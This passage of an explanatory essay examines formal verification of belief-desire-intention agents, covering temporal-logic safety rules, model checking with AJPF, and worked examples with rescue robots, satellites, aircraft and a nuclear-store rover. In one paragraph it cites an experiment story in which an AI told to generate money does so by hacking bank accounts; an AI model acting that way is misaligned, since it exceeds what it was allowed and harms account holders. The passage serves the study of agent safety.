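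In the third case, the faulty plan prevents a collision by luck. Someone who looked only at the result would see a correct turn. The right-reasons standard exposes the fault before it causes trouble on a day without oncoming traffic, but it does not protect against the false alarm in the second case.

Moral philosophers have a related debate about when someone deserves credit for a right action. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, discusses Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices only because a reputation for honesty is profitable. The grocer does the right thing but deserves no particular praise, since profit isn't what makes fair prices right. Arpaly holds that people deserve praise for a right action if they did it for the reasons that make it right. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, group Markovits with Arpaly. The opposing view is that the person must act because the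 action is right.

Philosophers and engineers care about motives for different reasons. Arpaly imagines a world in which the profit motive reliably leads to right actions, and she still thinks it accidental that the grocer acts well there. An engineer would have little reason to object to the grocer's motive in that world. Engineers' concern with motives is more practical, because a wrong reason may stop producing the right behaviour when conditions change. For example, a car that slows down near schools to save fuel might speed up if fuel became cheap.

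In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) argues that her account of moral worth has implausible implications when combined with utilitarianism, which judges actions by the happiness they produce. She counts this against utilitarianism. Her argument gives some support to the comparison in the third premise, but because it concerns people and what they deserve, it can't show that a machine with good reasons is safer than one with a good record.

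### The rule in logical notation

A program can check the standard only if someone writes it down precisely. Fisher and colleagues write it in a temporal logic, which describes how the truth of statements changes over time, and add symbols for what an agent believes and intends.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B | The agent believes | B beam_loose: it believes the beam is loose |
| I | The agent intends | I beam_lifted: it intends to get the beam lifted |
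| ◊ | At some future moment | ◊ bad: something bad will happen eventually |
| □ | At all future moments | □ safe: things will always be safe |
| ¬ | Not | ¬ I beam_lifted: it does not intend to get the beam lifted |
| ⇒ | If … then | rain ⇒ wet: if it rains, it is wet |

The rule against knowingly chosen harm is

B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ □¬Iφ,

where φ (phi) stands for anything the agent might try to bring about. In words, an agent never takes on φ as an intention if it believes that φ will sooner or later have a bad result. If φ is the lifting of the beam, the rule forbids the second robot's choice and allows the first robot's.

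The position of the □ causes a problem. If the rule applies only at the start of a run, it ignores everything the agent learns later. If it applies at every moment, a brief belief that the beam is dangerous forbids the robot from ever lifting it, even after another robot has propped up the wall. A better version would be

□(B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ).

This forbids the intention for exactly as long as the agent believes the danger exists. It also makes the robot abandon a lift if the robot discovers halfway through that the wall will fall.

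### Testing the rule

A robot that never believes anything is dangerous always passes, because an if-then statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. A manufacturer could even make a failing robot pass by removing the component that recognises unstable walls.

Dennis and colleagues state the general safety requirement in a form that could close this gap. They replace □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, with □B¬bad. Read literally, the new formula requires the agent to always believe that nothing bad is happening, so an agent with no beliefs would fail. But they explain it in words as the agent never believing that something bad happens. That would be □¬B bad, which an agent with no beliefs satisfies. In a language that treats everything the agent can't derive as false, the two formulas are equivalent, so the gap remains.

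The rule also depends on how we read "implies". In ordinary logic, "if φ then bad" is false only when φ is true and the bad thing doesn't happen. The BDI logic that Fisher and colleagues cite also assumes that agents believe whatever follows from their beliefs. So a robot that believes the beam is not currently lifted also believes "if the beam is lifted, something bad will happen", because the first part is false. The rule would then stop the robot from intending to lift any beam that is still on the ground, and would likewise forbid every other goal the agent hasn't already achieved.

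A pessimistic robot has a similar problem. If it believes that something bad will eventually happen whatever it does, it believes "if φ, then something bad will happen" for every φ, and the rule forbids it to intend anything. Fisher and colleagues write of φ "leading to" something bad, so they clearly mean something else. To capture that, the arrow would have to mean that φ brings about harm that would not otherwise happen.

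In practice, engineers avoid the puzzle because the checker's language doesn't let them enter the rule as it stands. It allows only simple statements after B, such as "the beam is loose", not if-then statements. A programmer would have to give the robot a simple belief such as `unsafe(lift_beam)`, and the checker could then confirm that the robot never intends to lift the beam while it has this belief. This version is clear and easy to check, but the code that creates the belief now has to determine whether lifting the beam would hurt someone, and the checker doesn't test whether that code is right.

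The rule also doesn't cover harm that the robot considers possible but not certain. A robot may believe that lifting the beam has a one-in-five chance of bringing down the wall. The rule lets it go ahead because it doesn't believe that lifting the beam *will* lead to harm. Fisher and colleagues put probability first on their list of future work. They would like to verify that an agent avoids any option it considers more likely than the others to lead to a bad situation. They add that the properties should also take into account how serious each bad situation is.

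Their proposed wording would need more work. If it means that the chosen option may not be riskier than *any* other, the agent must always take the safest one, and a car would have to stay parked. If it means that the option may not be riskier than *all* the others, it forbids only the most dangerous choice. Cano Córdoba and colleagues face a similar problem when they compare a car's driving with the alternatives, so they leave out unreasonably slow cars, such as ones that stop when no other road user is near. A workable rule would probably need someone to set a limit on acceptable risk.

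The rule also applies only to goals, and an agent can pursue a harmless goal by harmful means. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment with a story in which a user tells an AI system to generate money and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. The 50 participants gave the system a mean blame rating of 78.4, compared with 45 for the user. Making money doesn't in itself lead to harm, so the rule permits that goal. If a BDI agent's plan contained hacking as a subgoal, the subgoal would become an intention and the rule would apply to it, but the rule wouldn't cover hacking that was a single action in the plan. The checker has a separate symbol for actions, so engineers could add a second rule to cover them.

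Finally, the rule never requires the agent to do anything. If a robot believes a wall is about to fall on someone and stays where it is, it has no forbidden intention. The other half of the standard, that the agent always tries to achieve its goals, helps only if a programmer has given the robot the goal of protecting people. If lifting the beam will injure one survivor and leaving it will trap two others in rising water, the rule forbids the lift and permits the robot to do nothing. Fisher and colleagues describe a competent person as someone who makes the safest decision that person considers possible, and this description would handle the case better than their formula does.

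### Careless beliefs

People don't always accept "I didn't know" as an excuse. Arpaly imagines that Jeanne says something rude to Joseph and hurts his feelings. If she comes from a culture where the phrase is harmless and has never met anyone who minds it, the hurt is an accident. If she is venting after a long day and doesn't care how he feels, she is to blame, and more so if she enjoys hurting him. The right-reasons standard easily rules out an agent that enjoys causing harm. But a robot that never checks whether a beam supports anything passes the standard, even though it is more like the indifferent Jeanne than the innocent one.

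Fisher and colleagues reply by separating the question of whether the system makes only correct choices, given what it believes about its surroundings, from the question of how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. They deal only with the first question, and expect the second to need more complex methods wherever the beliefs depend on continuous or uncertain information.

In the search-and-rescue example, Fisher and colleagues show that if the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found a human or that the area is empty. If engineers can establish separately that the sensors reliably detect people and the motors work, then the robot will find the human or the area really is empty. The guarantee then covers the outcome as well as the robot's beliefs, but it is only as reliable as the evidence about the sensors and motors.

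The division answers the objection as long as somebody does the second part. Calling a robot safe based on the first part alone would be misleading. Fisher and colleagues write that a robot whose sensors miss a buried survivor is not "incorrect", because it made the best decision it could with the information it had. That describes the agent fairly, but the survivor's family would be right to ask why anyone sent out a robot with such poor sensors.

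Some carelessness also belongs in the first part, because looking for information is a choice. Fisher and colleagues checked a rule for the unmanned aircraft that requires the agent to believe it has clearance whenever it believes it is taxiing. An agent that hasn't asked for clearance has no such belief, so it can't pass by staying ignorant. Engineers could similarly require the rubble robot to believe that a beam supports nothing before it intends to lift it. The first robot would then fail the check. Such rules make an agent more cautious, and possibly much slower, but they remove most of the advantage of knowing nothing.

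### Harm to the victims

A survivor under a fallen wall is hurt just as badly whichever robot lifted the beam. To the survivor, a standard that one robot meets and the other fails may seem to measure the wrong thing.

An argument in Gardner's essay supports this complaint. Gardner rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that all reasons for action are reasons to try because trying is the most anyone can do. Gardner argues that a person who can't swim has no reason to try to rescue someone from a stormy sea, because trying would be pointless, but still has a reason to rescue them. This is why the person on the shore is horrified and can't just walk past. If Gardner is right, the fact that nobody can guarantee success doesn't mean that only the attempt matters.

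Fisher and colleagues can accept this. They claim that engineers can guarantee only what an agent tries to do, not that success is unimportant. In their satellite example, they can't prove that the satellite will never leave its path, but they can prove that its agent will try to return once it believes the satellite has drifted off. The satellite's owners still want it to stay on the path, and they will want to fix it if it keeps drifting off, however hard its agent tries to return.

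The standard is therefore suited to deciding what to repair and to ruling out one cause of harm before anyone is hurt. It shouldn't be the basis for deciding whether victims receive compensation or whether a system stays in service.

### Counting outcomes without a model

One objection to the first premise is that an insurer can find out how often a type of car crashes by counting the crashes, without a complete model of the world. If the right-reasons standard is attractive only because nobody can guarantee outcomes, a good estimate of the outcomes might work just as well, and regulators do use outcome measures.

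The objection is correct, but counting crashes has limits too. If a car completes n independent trips without a crash, statisticians can be 95% confident that its crash rate is below roughly 3/n per trip. Showing with the same confidence that it crashes on fewer than one trip in a million would take about three million trips without a crash. The result would also apply only to conditions and software similar to those tested. Engineers can check the agent's choices for combinations of beliefs that might never come up in three million trips, and they can repeat the check after every change to the program.

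Counts also can't distinguish between the two rubble robots. If each injures one person in a thousand lifts, their records are the same, although one of them knew about the danger every time. But a check of the agent's choices can't reveal that its sensors fail in the rain, while a record of crashes would. The first premise is therefore a good argument for adding a check of choices to the count, but a poor one for giving up the count.

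### Who decides what is right?

Somebody has to define the word "bad" in the formula. If an agent's programmers leave something terrible out of that definition, the agent could do it and still pass every check.

Arpaly describes an extremist, Ron, who believes that killing is generally permissible but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would like to kill Tamara and refrains only because she is Jewish. He spares her because he wants to do right, and sparing her is right, but her being Jewish is not what makes it right. If we checked Ron's choices against his own principles, we would find nothing wrong. An agent that has learned or been given a bad principle would pass the same check.

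For aircraft, Fisher and colleagues use requirements that have public authority. Regulators require an unmanned aircraft to be at least equivalent to a human pilot. That equivalence is hard to define, so they began with the Rules of the Air, where officials have already written down what a good pilot does. They translated only three of these rules, which they call a very small subset. They also found that translating rules can expose inconsistencies in them, because a program can't handle conflicting rules the way a sensible pilot might.

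Household robots and robots at earthquake sites have no equivalent of the Rules of the Air. Someone would have to decide how much risk to one survivor is acceptable to save another, and a proof that the robot follows the decision wouldn't show that the decision was right. An advantage of written requirements is that people outside the company can read them and object. Anyone who saw the beer robot's rule next to the limit it was supposed to enforce could point out the mistake.

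## How can it be proved that an agent always chooses for the required reasons?

Once engineers have written a rule about an agent's beliefs and intentions, they have to show that the program follows it. Model checking covers every run the program could have, while tests cover only the runs the engineers tried.

Dennis and colleagues check the program itself, whereas many model checkers work on a simplified mathematical model that may differ from the program. Gwendolen's interpreter is a Java program, and they run it inside Java PathFinder, a checker from NASA's Ames Research Center. Java PathFinder replaces the virtual machine that normally runs Java programs. Wherever a run could continue in more than one way, it saves the program's state, follows one continuation, then goes back and follows the next. AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) extends it to check at each state whether the agent's beliefs,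 goals, intentions and actions satisfy a property.

A program that always runs the same way has only one path for a model checker to explore. Webster, Cameron and colleagues explain in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* that branching comes mainly from parallel threads in Java and from uncertainty about the agent's surroundings. To represent this uncertainty, engineers replace the sensors with a small program that sends perceptions at random. AJPF treats each random choice as a branch and follows every outcome.

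A later paper by Dennis, also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives a small example. A vehicle's agent has two plans, to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and to follow a path if it believes there is one. The property to prove is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. Each perception can be present or absent, so there are four cases to check. If the agent perceives both an obstacle and a path, both plans apply and it chooses the one with the higher priority. If the programmer gave the path plan priority, the agent follows the path instead of trying to stop, which violates the property. Dennis writes that mistakes in handling several events at once are typical of the errors this method finds.

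When AJPF finds a run that violates the property, it returns that run as a counterexample. Here the engineer would see that the agent held both beliefs and followed the path, and could then correct the priority and repeat the check. A successful check returns no counterexample and applies only to that property, that version of the program and the perceptions the engineers supplied.

AJPF's properties use five symbols for the agent and its surroundings, each defined by something the checker can look up.

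| Symbol | When it is true |
|---|---|
| B f | The agent's stored beliefs include f, or f follows from them by the program's rules |
| G f | f is among the agent's goals |
| I f | f is among the agent's goals, and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| A f | f was the last action to change the surroundings, and this agent performed it |
| P f | f is true in the surroundings, usually a simulation |

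### When may the search robot leave?

The earthquake robot of Dennis and colleagues has the goal of being able to leave the area. One of its Gwendolen plans reads:

`+!leave : { B area_empty } <- +leave;`

The trigger is the new goal `leave`, the braces contain the context condition, and the step after the arrow adds the belief `leave`. The robot has five plans for this goal.

| What the robot believes | What it does |
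|---|---|
| It is not in any square yet, and some square is unchecked | Goes to an unchecked square |
| There is no human in its square, and another square is unchecked | Records its square as empty and goes to the other one |
| There is no human in its square, and no other square is unchecked | Records its square as empty |
| There is a human in its square | Records that it has found someone |
| The whole area is empty | Records that it can leave |

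A separate rule supplies the belief that the area is empty once the robot believes this of every square. The property to prove is

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty)),

where ∨ means "or". Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it must believe either that it has found someone or that the area is empty.

Dennis and colleagues used a three-by-three grid. Suppose, for simplicity, that the robot visits the squares in a fixed order and gets one sensor reading in each. After its first move, the run splits into two branches. In one, the sensors report a human and the robot records a find, so the "found" half of the property is true when it leaves. In the other, the sensors report nothing, so the robot records the square as empty and moves to the second square, where the run splits again.

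By the ninth square there are ten branches. Nine end with a find. In the tenth, the robot records all nine squares as empty, so it believes the area is empty. In every branch where the robot believes it can leave, it also has one of the two required beliefs, so the property holds.

If a survivor is buried in the fifth square and the sensors miss them, the robot records the square as empty, concludes that the whole area is empty, and leaves. AJPF has already covered this case. Its simulated surroundings contain sensor reports but no people or rubble, so this run is the same as the one in which the fifth square really is empty. The property is still true because it requires only that the robot believes the area is empty.

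A mistake in the plans, however, would make the property false. Suppose a programmer had let the robot leave when no square was unchecked, and had given this plan priority. The program doesn't count the robot's own square as unchecked, so the robot would decide to leave as soon as it reached the ninth square. The counterexample would show eight squares recorded as empty, the move to the ninth and the robot's belief that it could leave. An ordinary test could easily miss this mistake, because the robot would seem to behave correctly if there was a survivor in one of the first eight squares or no survivor at all.

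A robot that never moves would also pass, because it would never believe it could leave. Dennis and colleagues therefore also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has been in every square. AJPF's language has no word for "every", so they listed the nine squares one by one, which means the proof doesn't cover a larger grid.

The belief names in the property must also match those in the program. The published formula uses `can_leave`, while the printed part of the program stores `leave`, presumably the same belief. If an engineer entered a name that the program never stored, the first half of the property would never be true, and the check would pass without testing anything.

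### The satellite that tries to return

With random perceptions, some branch always contains a report that the satellite has drifted off its path. The property that Fisher and colleagues proved therefore concerns only what the agent intends once it believes this:

□(B ¬on_path ⇒ ◊I on_path).

By AJPF's definition of an intention, the agent must have selected a plan for returning as well as having the goal.

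Fisher and colleagues considered a satellite that is pushed off its path by fuel venting from a broken line. The agent first has to deal with the thruster, for example by switching valves, and then calculate a new route. If a message arrives meanwhile asking the satellite to move somewhere else, the agent can end up trying to move to two places at once. Fisher and colleagues found this bug when they tried and failed to prove that, under suitable conditions, the agent would always eventually get onto the path. A tester would have seen the bug only by sending the message at just the wrong moment.

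They also relaxed their assumptions to allow thruster faults that the agent can't repair. They could then no longer prove that the satellite returns, but they could still prove that the agent eventually either believes it is on the path or has told ground control about the problem.

Model checking can find errors in a program that engineers have already tested. In a separate project, Dennis and colleagues had written agents for satellites that fly in formation, without planning to verify them. They had tested the agents on physical models and in simulation, where a "gremlin" program broke hardware at chosen moments. Model checking then revealed cases that the agents' plans didn't cover. A thruster might be reported broken after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre, or break again just after a successful repair. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases.

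### Three Rules of the Air

For the unmanned aircraft, Fisher and colleagues proved that their agent satisfied these versions of the three rules.

| Rule of the Air | Property |
|---|---|
| Turn right for head-on traffic | Whenever the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it believes the aircraft's direction is to the right |
| Turn left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise | Whenever the agent believes it is turning for navigation near an aerodrome and has no belief that it was told otherwise, it does not believe its direction is to the right |
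| Get permission before taxiing | Whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance |

The first two properties would contradict each other if an object approached head-on during a navigation turn near an aerodrome. The agent would have to both believe and not believe that its direction was to the right. A program can satisfy both properties only if the agent never believes that all these conditions hold at once. So when the agent starts to believe that an object is approaching, it must stop treating its turn as navigation.

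Webster and colleagues checked a larger aircraft agent against 23 properties and wrote the head-on rule differently. In their version, if the agent believes an intruder is on a collision course, it eventually believes it is in its emergency avoidance phase. The formula doesn't mention turning right because they rely on a separate route planner to produce the right turn. They also use this formula for the requirements that a commander must take all possible measures to avoid a collision and that aircraft must not fly dangerously close together.

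"Eventually" also sets no deadline, so an agent that entered the avoidance phase only after the collision would satisfy the formula. The version by Fisher and colleagues is stricter, because the belief about direction must be true at the same moment as the belief about the approaching object. Anyone who relies on such a proof should therefore read the formula as well as the rule.

Fifteen of the requirements that Webster and colleagues checked came from interviews about good airmanship rather than from the written rules. One is that the agent must keep checking its radio system for instructions from air traffic control throughout the flight. Checking with AJPF showed that one version of the agent violated a requirement, so the team traced the error, corrected the program and checked it again.

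### Do these properties show why the agent acted?

An aircraft that always turned right would satisfy the first rule in the table, even if its belief about oncoming traffic played no part in the turn, because the formula requires only that the two beliefs occur together. The taxiing property works in the other direction and rules out taxiing without the belief in clearance, but it doesn't include the reason for taxiing either.

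The way AJPF searches makes the evidence stronger than the formula alone suggests. Dennis and colleagues also checked a cruise control agent for the property

□(A accelerate ⇒ B safe),

which says that the car accelerates only if it believes this is safe. The simulated surroundings send the report "safe" in some runs and withhold it in others, in every combination with the other perceptions. The proof therefore shows that the agent never accelerates without this belief, whatever else it believes. If engineers also find a run in which the agent does accelerate, they know that the belief is a necessary condition for an action the agent really takes. A record of past journeys couldn't establish this, because on those journeys the belief and the action might have coincided by chance.

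A necessary condition is only part of a reason. The cruise control program has one plan that accelerates to reach the speed limit and another that accelerates when the driver presses the pedal. Both require the belief that it is safe, so the property doesn't distinguish between them. Engineers can get closer to the full reason by including goals in the property. For cars in a convoy, or platoon, Dennis reports a proof that a car with the goal of joining never starts to join unless it believes the leader has agreed. This property connects a goal, a belief and an action, but AJPF's language has no symbol for "because".

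Proving the formula supports only the claim that the agent never acts without the required beliefs. An engineer can also look up in the program which plans contain an action and what each of them requires. Together with the proof, this supports the stronger claim that the agent acts for the required reasons.

### Choosing the least bad option

An agent that refuses every plan that breaks a rule can do nothing when all the available plans break one. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, describe an agent that uses a given ethical policy to select plans. They show that engineers can verify that the agent chooses the available plan it believes is most ethical.

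*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* describes an earlier prototype, for which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues extended Gwendolen into a language called Ethan. An Ethan agent normally uses its ordinary plans, which the researchers assume are ethical. If it has no plan left, or the plans it has tried haven't worked, it requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent's policy ranks these concerns by seriousness.

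Suppose an unmanned aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. The planner offers three places to land, and a higher number means a more serious concern.

| Landing place | Concerns at risk |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), the aircraft itself (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
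| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent compares the most serious concerns first, which rules out the field with people. The other two places are equal at rank 4, but the power lines add a concern of rank 3, so the agent chooses the road. It doesn't consider how likely each kind of harm is or how bad it would be. A slight risk to one person therefore counts for more than near-certain damage to a power station.

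Dennis and colleagues checked a different scenario, in which an intruder keeps flying towards the aircraft after it has turned right as the rules require. The planner offers three plans: turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right; return to base, which risks a collision with another aircraft; or make an emergency landing, which risks that collision, one on the ground and a breach of the 500-foot rule. AJPF explored the cases in which each plan succeeded or failed.

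For each of four concerns, the team proved that if the agent chooses a plan that violates the concern, every other plan it has not yet tried violates one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

These four properties don't quite prove that the agent picks the best plan. Once turning left has failed, both remaining plans risk a collision with another aircraft, the most serious concern. An agent that made an emergency landing would therefore satisfy all four properties, even though it ranks returning to base higher. Dennis and colleagues write that further properties of the same kind can prove the agent always chooses the most ethical option.

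Dennis and colleagues had the agent store extra beliefs about which plans were open, which it had already tried and which concerns each plan violated, so that its reasons would be visible to AJPF. This partly makes up for the missing "because", since a property can compare the chosen plan with the alternatives. But Dennis and colleagues consider it undesirable to add beliefs only for verification, because the added beliefs could affect how the program runs.

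The proof also relies on the planner's labels without checking them. In the intruder scenario, the planner labelled the left turn only as a breach of the turn-right rule, even though the intruder had just matched the aircraft's previous turn. The intruder then matched the left turn too. If the label had included the risk of a collision, the agent would have had less reason to try the turn first. With either label, the agent would pass a check that it follows its policy.

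Later work has the same aim. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) summarises the result as a proof that the agent violates a principle only if all its other options are worse. Petri nets are diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as a process advances. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses them to specify and verify models of ethical decisions that take risk into account. An engineer who used such a model for a BDI agent would also have to show that the agent's program matched it.

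### How large can the agent be?

The published checks involve small agents, but some took more than an hour. Dennis and colleagues ran their satellite-formation checks on a laptop with a dual-core 2.8 GHz processor. A state here combines the program's state with the checker's progress through the property.

| What the check covered | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite with no failures | 33 | 10 s |
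| One satellite, one thruster may fail | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters may fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| A leader that puts four satellites in a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| A leader that moves four satellites from a square to a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The rows concern different properties, so they give only a rough idea of how the checking time grows. The number of states also doesn't determine the time. The leader's check for the line had fewer than half as many states as the check with one faulty thruster but took more than twice as long. The program may need a lot of logical reasoning to work out each new state, and AJPF has to run all of it.

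The size of the search depends mostly on the number of perceptions. If each of n perceptions can be present or absent, there are 2ⁿ combinations every time the agent acts. Four perceptions give 16 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove that a satellite would reach its position even if any of its three thrusters needed repair. The checker could not build a search of that size in reasonable time, so they proved it for one thruster. A faster computer would help, but each extra perception can double the work.

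Engineers can reduce the search by ruling out combinations of perceptions they don't expect. The cruise control agent has four perceptions: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking and the driver is accelerating. If the driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time, 12 of the 16 combinations remain. Dennis reports that assuming this, and that drivers accelerate only when it is safe, cut one check from 4,906 states to 1,677 and from about 32 minutes to about 8.

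The smaller check can miss errors because it relies on assumptions. Dennis's team altered the program so that it no longer overrode a driver who accelerated in an unsafe situation. The altered program failed the full check but passed the smaller one, which assumed that drivers never accelerated in unsafe situations. The team therefore uses a separate monitor to report when events violate an assumption.

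Even the full check depends on assumptions. In the satellite work, the perceptions changed only when the agent acted, as if its reasoning took no time. Dennis and colleagues also chose the possible perceptions by hand, by reading the code that turns sensor data into beliefs. They would like to automate this step so that nobody overlooks an input, because AJPF can't explore a perception that is missing from the list.

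Another way to save time is to check agents separately, so that no search has to include every combination of their states. For a team of two rescue robots, Dennis and colleagues proved that the searcher sends a message when it finds someone, and that the lifter frees the person if it receives the message. If messages always arrive, it follows that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe the person is free.

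These difficulties are why Fisher wants to keep the agent small. In his interview with Muehlhauser, he hoped that 1,000 logical rules, or even 100, could replace a network of 100,000 nodes. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) similarly recommends giving a system's executive decisions to a symbolic component, such as a BDI agent, so that engineers can verify them. This keeps the proof manageable, but the proof then doesn't cover route planning or image recognition.

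*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) proves that no program can decide, for an arbitrary agent and any non-trivial set of rules, whether the agent will always choose permitted actions, so better checkers cannot make the method work for every possible agent. AJPF avoids this limit because the agents it checks have a finite number of states. The small grid and the short list of perceptions therefore help make the proofs possible.

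AJPF also can't express deadlines. For the platoon, Dennis's team used a different checker, UPPAAL, to verify how long it takes a car to join, and replaced the agents' programs with simplified models. Fisher told Muehlhauser that he would like to verify, for example, that a robot is at least 80% likely to believe that someone has made a request and then intend to reply within 30 seconds. Such a statement combines belief, intention, time and probability, and in 2014 researchers had not studied logics with all four in much detail.

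### When the agent's plans change

A proof about an agent's program may no longer apply if the program changes. Stringer and colleagues consider a Mars rover whose usual way of driving between two points stops working. In their proposed design, the rover detects that the action no longer has the expected result and marks it as unreliable. A planner then searches for a replacement, such as a different route, and inserts it into the existing plan. If no suitable replacement exists, the rover learns a new description of what its actions do.

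Stringer and colleagues assume that engineers generally have to verify the agent again after such a change, and propose using AJPF for this. They hope to identify cases that don't need a new check, such as when the new action achieves some or all of what the old one did. They had not yet built the system when they described it.

Replacing an action with another that has the same intended result may still invalidate a proof. Engineers might prove that a car uses `accelerate` only when it believes this is safe. If `boost` then replaced `accelerate`, the property would remain true even if the car used `boost` when it believed this was unsafe. Someone would have to update the property and repeat the check. A rover that has stopped on Mars may be able to wait an hour for the result, but a car on a motorway would need a safe plan, verified in advance, to follow in the meantime.

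## What happens when the agent's beliefs are wrong?

A proof that a robot never does what it believes is dangerous protects people only if the robot's beliefs about danger are true. The agent receives sensor measurements only as beliefs produced by the abstraction engine, so an error in the measurements or in their conversion can make a correct agent do harm.

### From a sensor reading to a belief

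For example, each thruster on the satellites of Dennis and colleagues reports the pressure in its two incoming fuel lines and its output line, along with its current and voltage. If the output pressure is below 1, the abstraction engine gives the agent the belief that the thruster is broken, and it withdraws that belief if the pressure rises above 1. The agent does not receive the reading itself, so it cannot tell a pressure of 65.3 from one of 1.2.

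A faulty gauge could show a pressure of 65 when the line is empty. Or the gauge could be right but the threshold too low, so that a thruster with a slow leak counts as working until almost all the pressure has gone. Some beliefs don't come from a measurement. After switching a thruster to its second fuel line, the abstraction engine waits and then withdraws the belief that the thruster is broken, without checking the pressure. If the second line is also empty, then until the next pressure reading the agent wrongly believes that the thruster works.

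An agent's beliefs can also be wrong because of how they are calculated. The cruise control agent accelerates only if it believes this is safe, and a formula determines that belief from the cars' positions, speeds, braking power and reaction time. If an engineer entered too short a reaction time, the agent could wrongly believe that accelerating is safe, even with perfect sensors.

### A correct agent with an imperfect detector

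Suppose engineers have proved that a delivery robot never advances while it believes its way is blocked, but its detector misses 2% of obstacles. (The numbers are invented.) The robot takes one reading at each obstacle and advances unless it believes the way is blocked. In 1,000 encounters with obstacles, it stops about 980 times and advances the other 20 or so times, when the detector misses the obstacle. The robot's beliefs fully justify each of these advances, and all 1,000 decisions satisfy the property that the engineers proved.

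The proof is still useful because it rules out every other reason for choosing to advance. If the motors carry out the agent's commands, the robot advances towards an obstacle only when the detector has missed it, so the rate of unsafe advances can't exceed the detector's miss rate. Without the proof, a faulty plan might cause unsafe advances in addition to the 20.

The engineers could buy a better detector or have the robot take two readings and stop if either reports an obstacle. If the errors were independent, the robot would miss only 0.04% of obstacles, or fewer than one in 1,000. But a camera that can't detect a glass door will probably miss it twice. The robot would also make more unnecessary stops. If each reading has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the robot would stop on almost 10% of clear paths.

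### Combining the agent's proof with evidence about its sensors

Engineers can connect the two kinds of evidence with assume-guarantee reasoning. For each component, they state what it needs from its surroundings (the assumption) and what it provides if that need is met (the guarantee). They check each component separately and then show that the guarantees of some components satisfy the assumptions of others.

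Dennis and colleagues assumed that their search robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square, that it is never wrong about which square it has reached, and that the human stays still. Model checking had already shown that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has been in every square.

These statements imply that the robot finds the human. If it never believed that it saw a human, it would at some point believe it was in the human's square, and by the assumption about movement it would really be there. By the assumption about sensors, it would then believe it saw the human, which is a contradiction. The argument also needs the assumption that the human stays still, because otherwise the human could keep moving to squares the robot has already left.

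If the sensors miss even one survivor, the sensor assumption is false, and the theorem guarantees nothing about that search.

### A rover in a nuclear waste store

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2022) applies assume-guarantee reasoning to a complete robot, a simulated rover that inspects 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. A Gwendolen agent decides where the rover goes next. The agent and three other components each have a contract, which consists of an assumption and guarantees.

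| Component | What it guarantees | How the team checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | It gives a single estimate of the rover's position | Read the code |
| Navigation | It reports arrival when the estimated position is the point the agent chose | Ran 47 simulated trips |
| Radiation sensor | It labels readings below 120 green, readings from 120 up to 250 orange, and readings of 250 or more red | Wrote a proof by hand |
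| Agent | It inspects each waypoint it reaches, goes on to the next if the reading is green, and otherwise returns to the entrance | Used model checking |

The agent's contract assumes only that the radiation status is green, orange or red, and the radiation sensor always outputs one of these. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore conclude that the agent's guarantees will eventually hold if the rover has a single estimated position and the radiation reading isn't negative.

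This result does not rule out false beliefs about position or radiation. No contract requires the estimated position to be close to the true one, so a localisation component that always placed the rover three metres too far to the left would pass. The proof for the radiation sensor likewise assumes that the reading equals the radiation at the waypoint. If the sensor read 10 units too low, a level of 125 would be classed as green and the rover would carry on.

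For the navigation trips, the team did compare the rover's true position with its goal. On average, the rover stopped 21.4 cm away. The team had set a tolerance of 25 cm in each direction and concluded that navigation met its contract. But at least one of the 47 trips exceeded that tolerance, which allows at most about 35 cm even along the diagonal. The worst trip ended 43 cm from the goal. The paper's standard deviation of 4 mm can't be right, because with one trip at 8 cm and another at 43 cm, it must be at least 3.7 cm.

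Simulation could reveal little about localisation because the simulated sensors had no noise, so the team read the localisation code instead. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, discusses how to define a level of confidence for each component's verification. That would help here, because a thorough check of the agent can't make up for a weak check of the position it relies on.

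The agent's belief that it has inspected a waypoint doesn't come from a sensor. Its `inspect` action doesn't name a waypoint, so the agent could skip waypoint 4 and still satisfy the first version of the property by inspecting waypoint 5. The team therefore also checked that the agent believes it has inspected each waypoint. However, the agent's plan adds this belief immediately after the action, without checking that a reading arrived.

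*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example of proving that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. The paper suggests translating such properties into ordinary language for people without formal training. A translation that left out "believe" would greatly overstate what the engineers had proved, because the agent could be wrong about where it is.

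### Monitoring the assumptions

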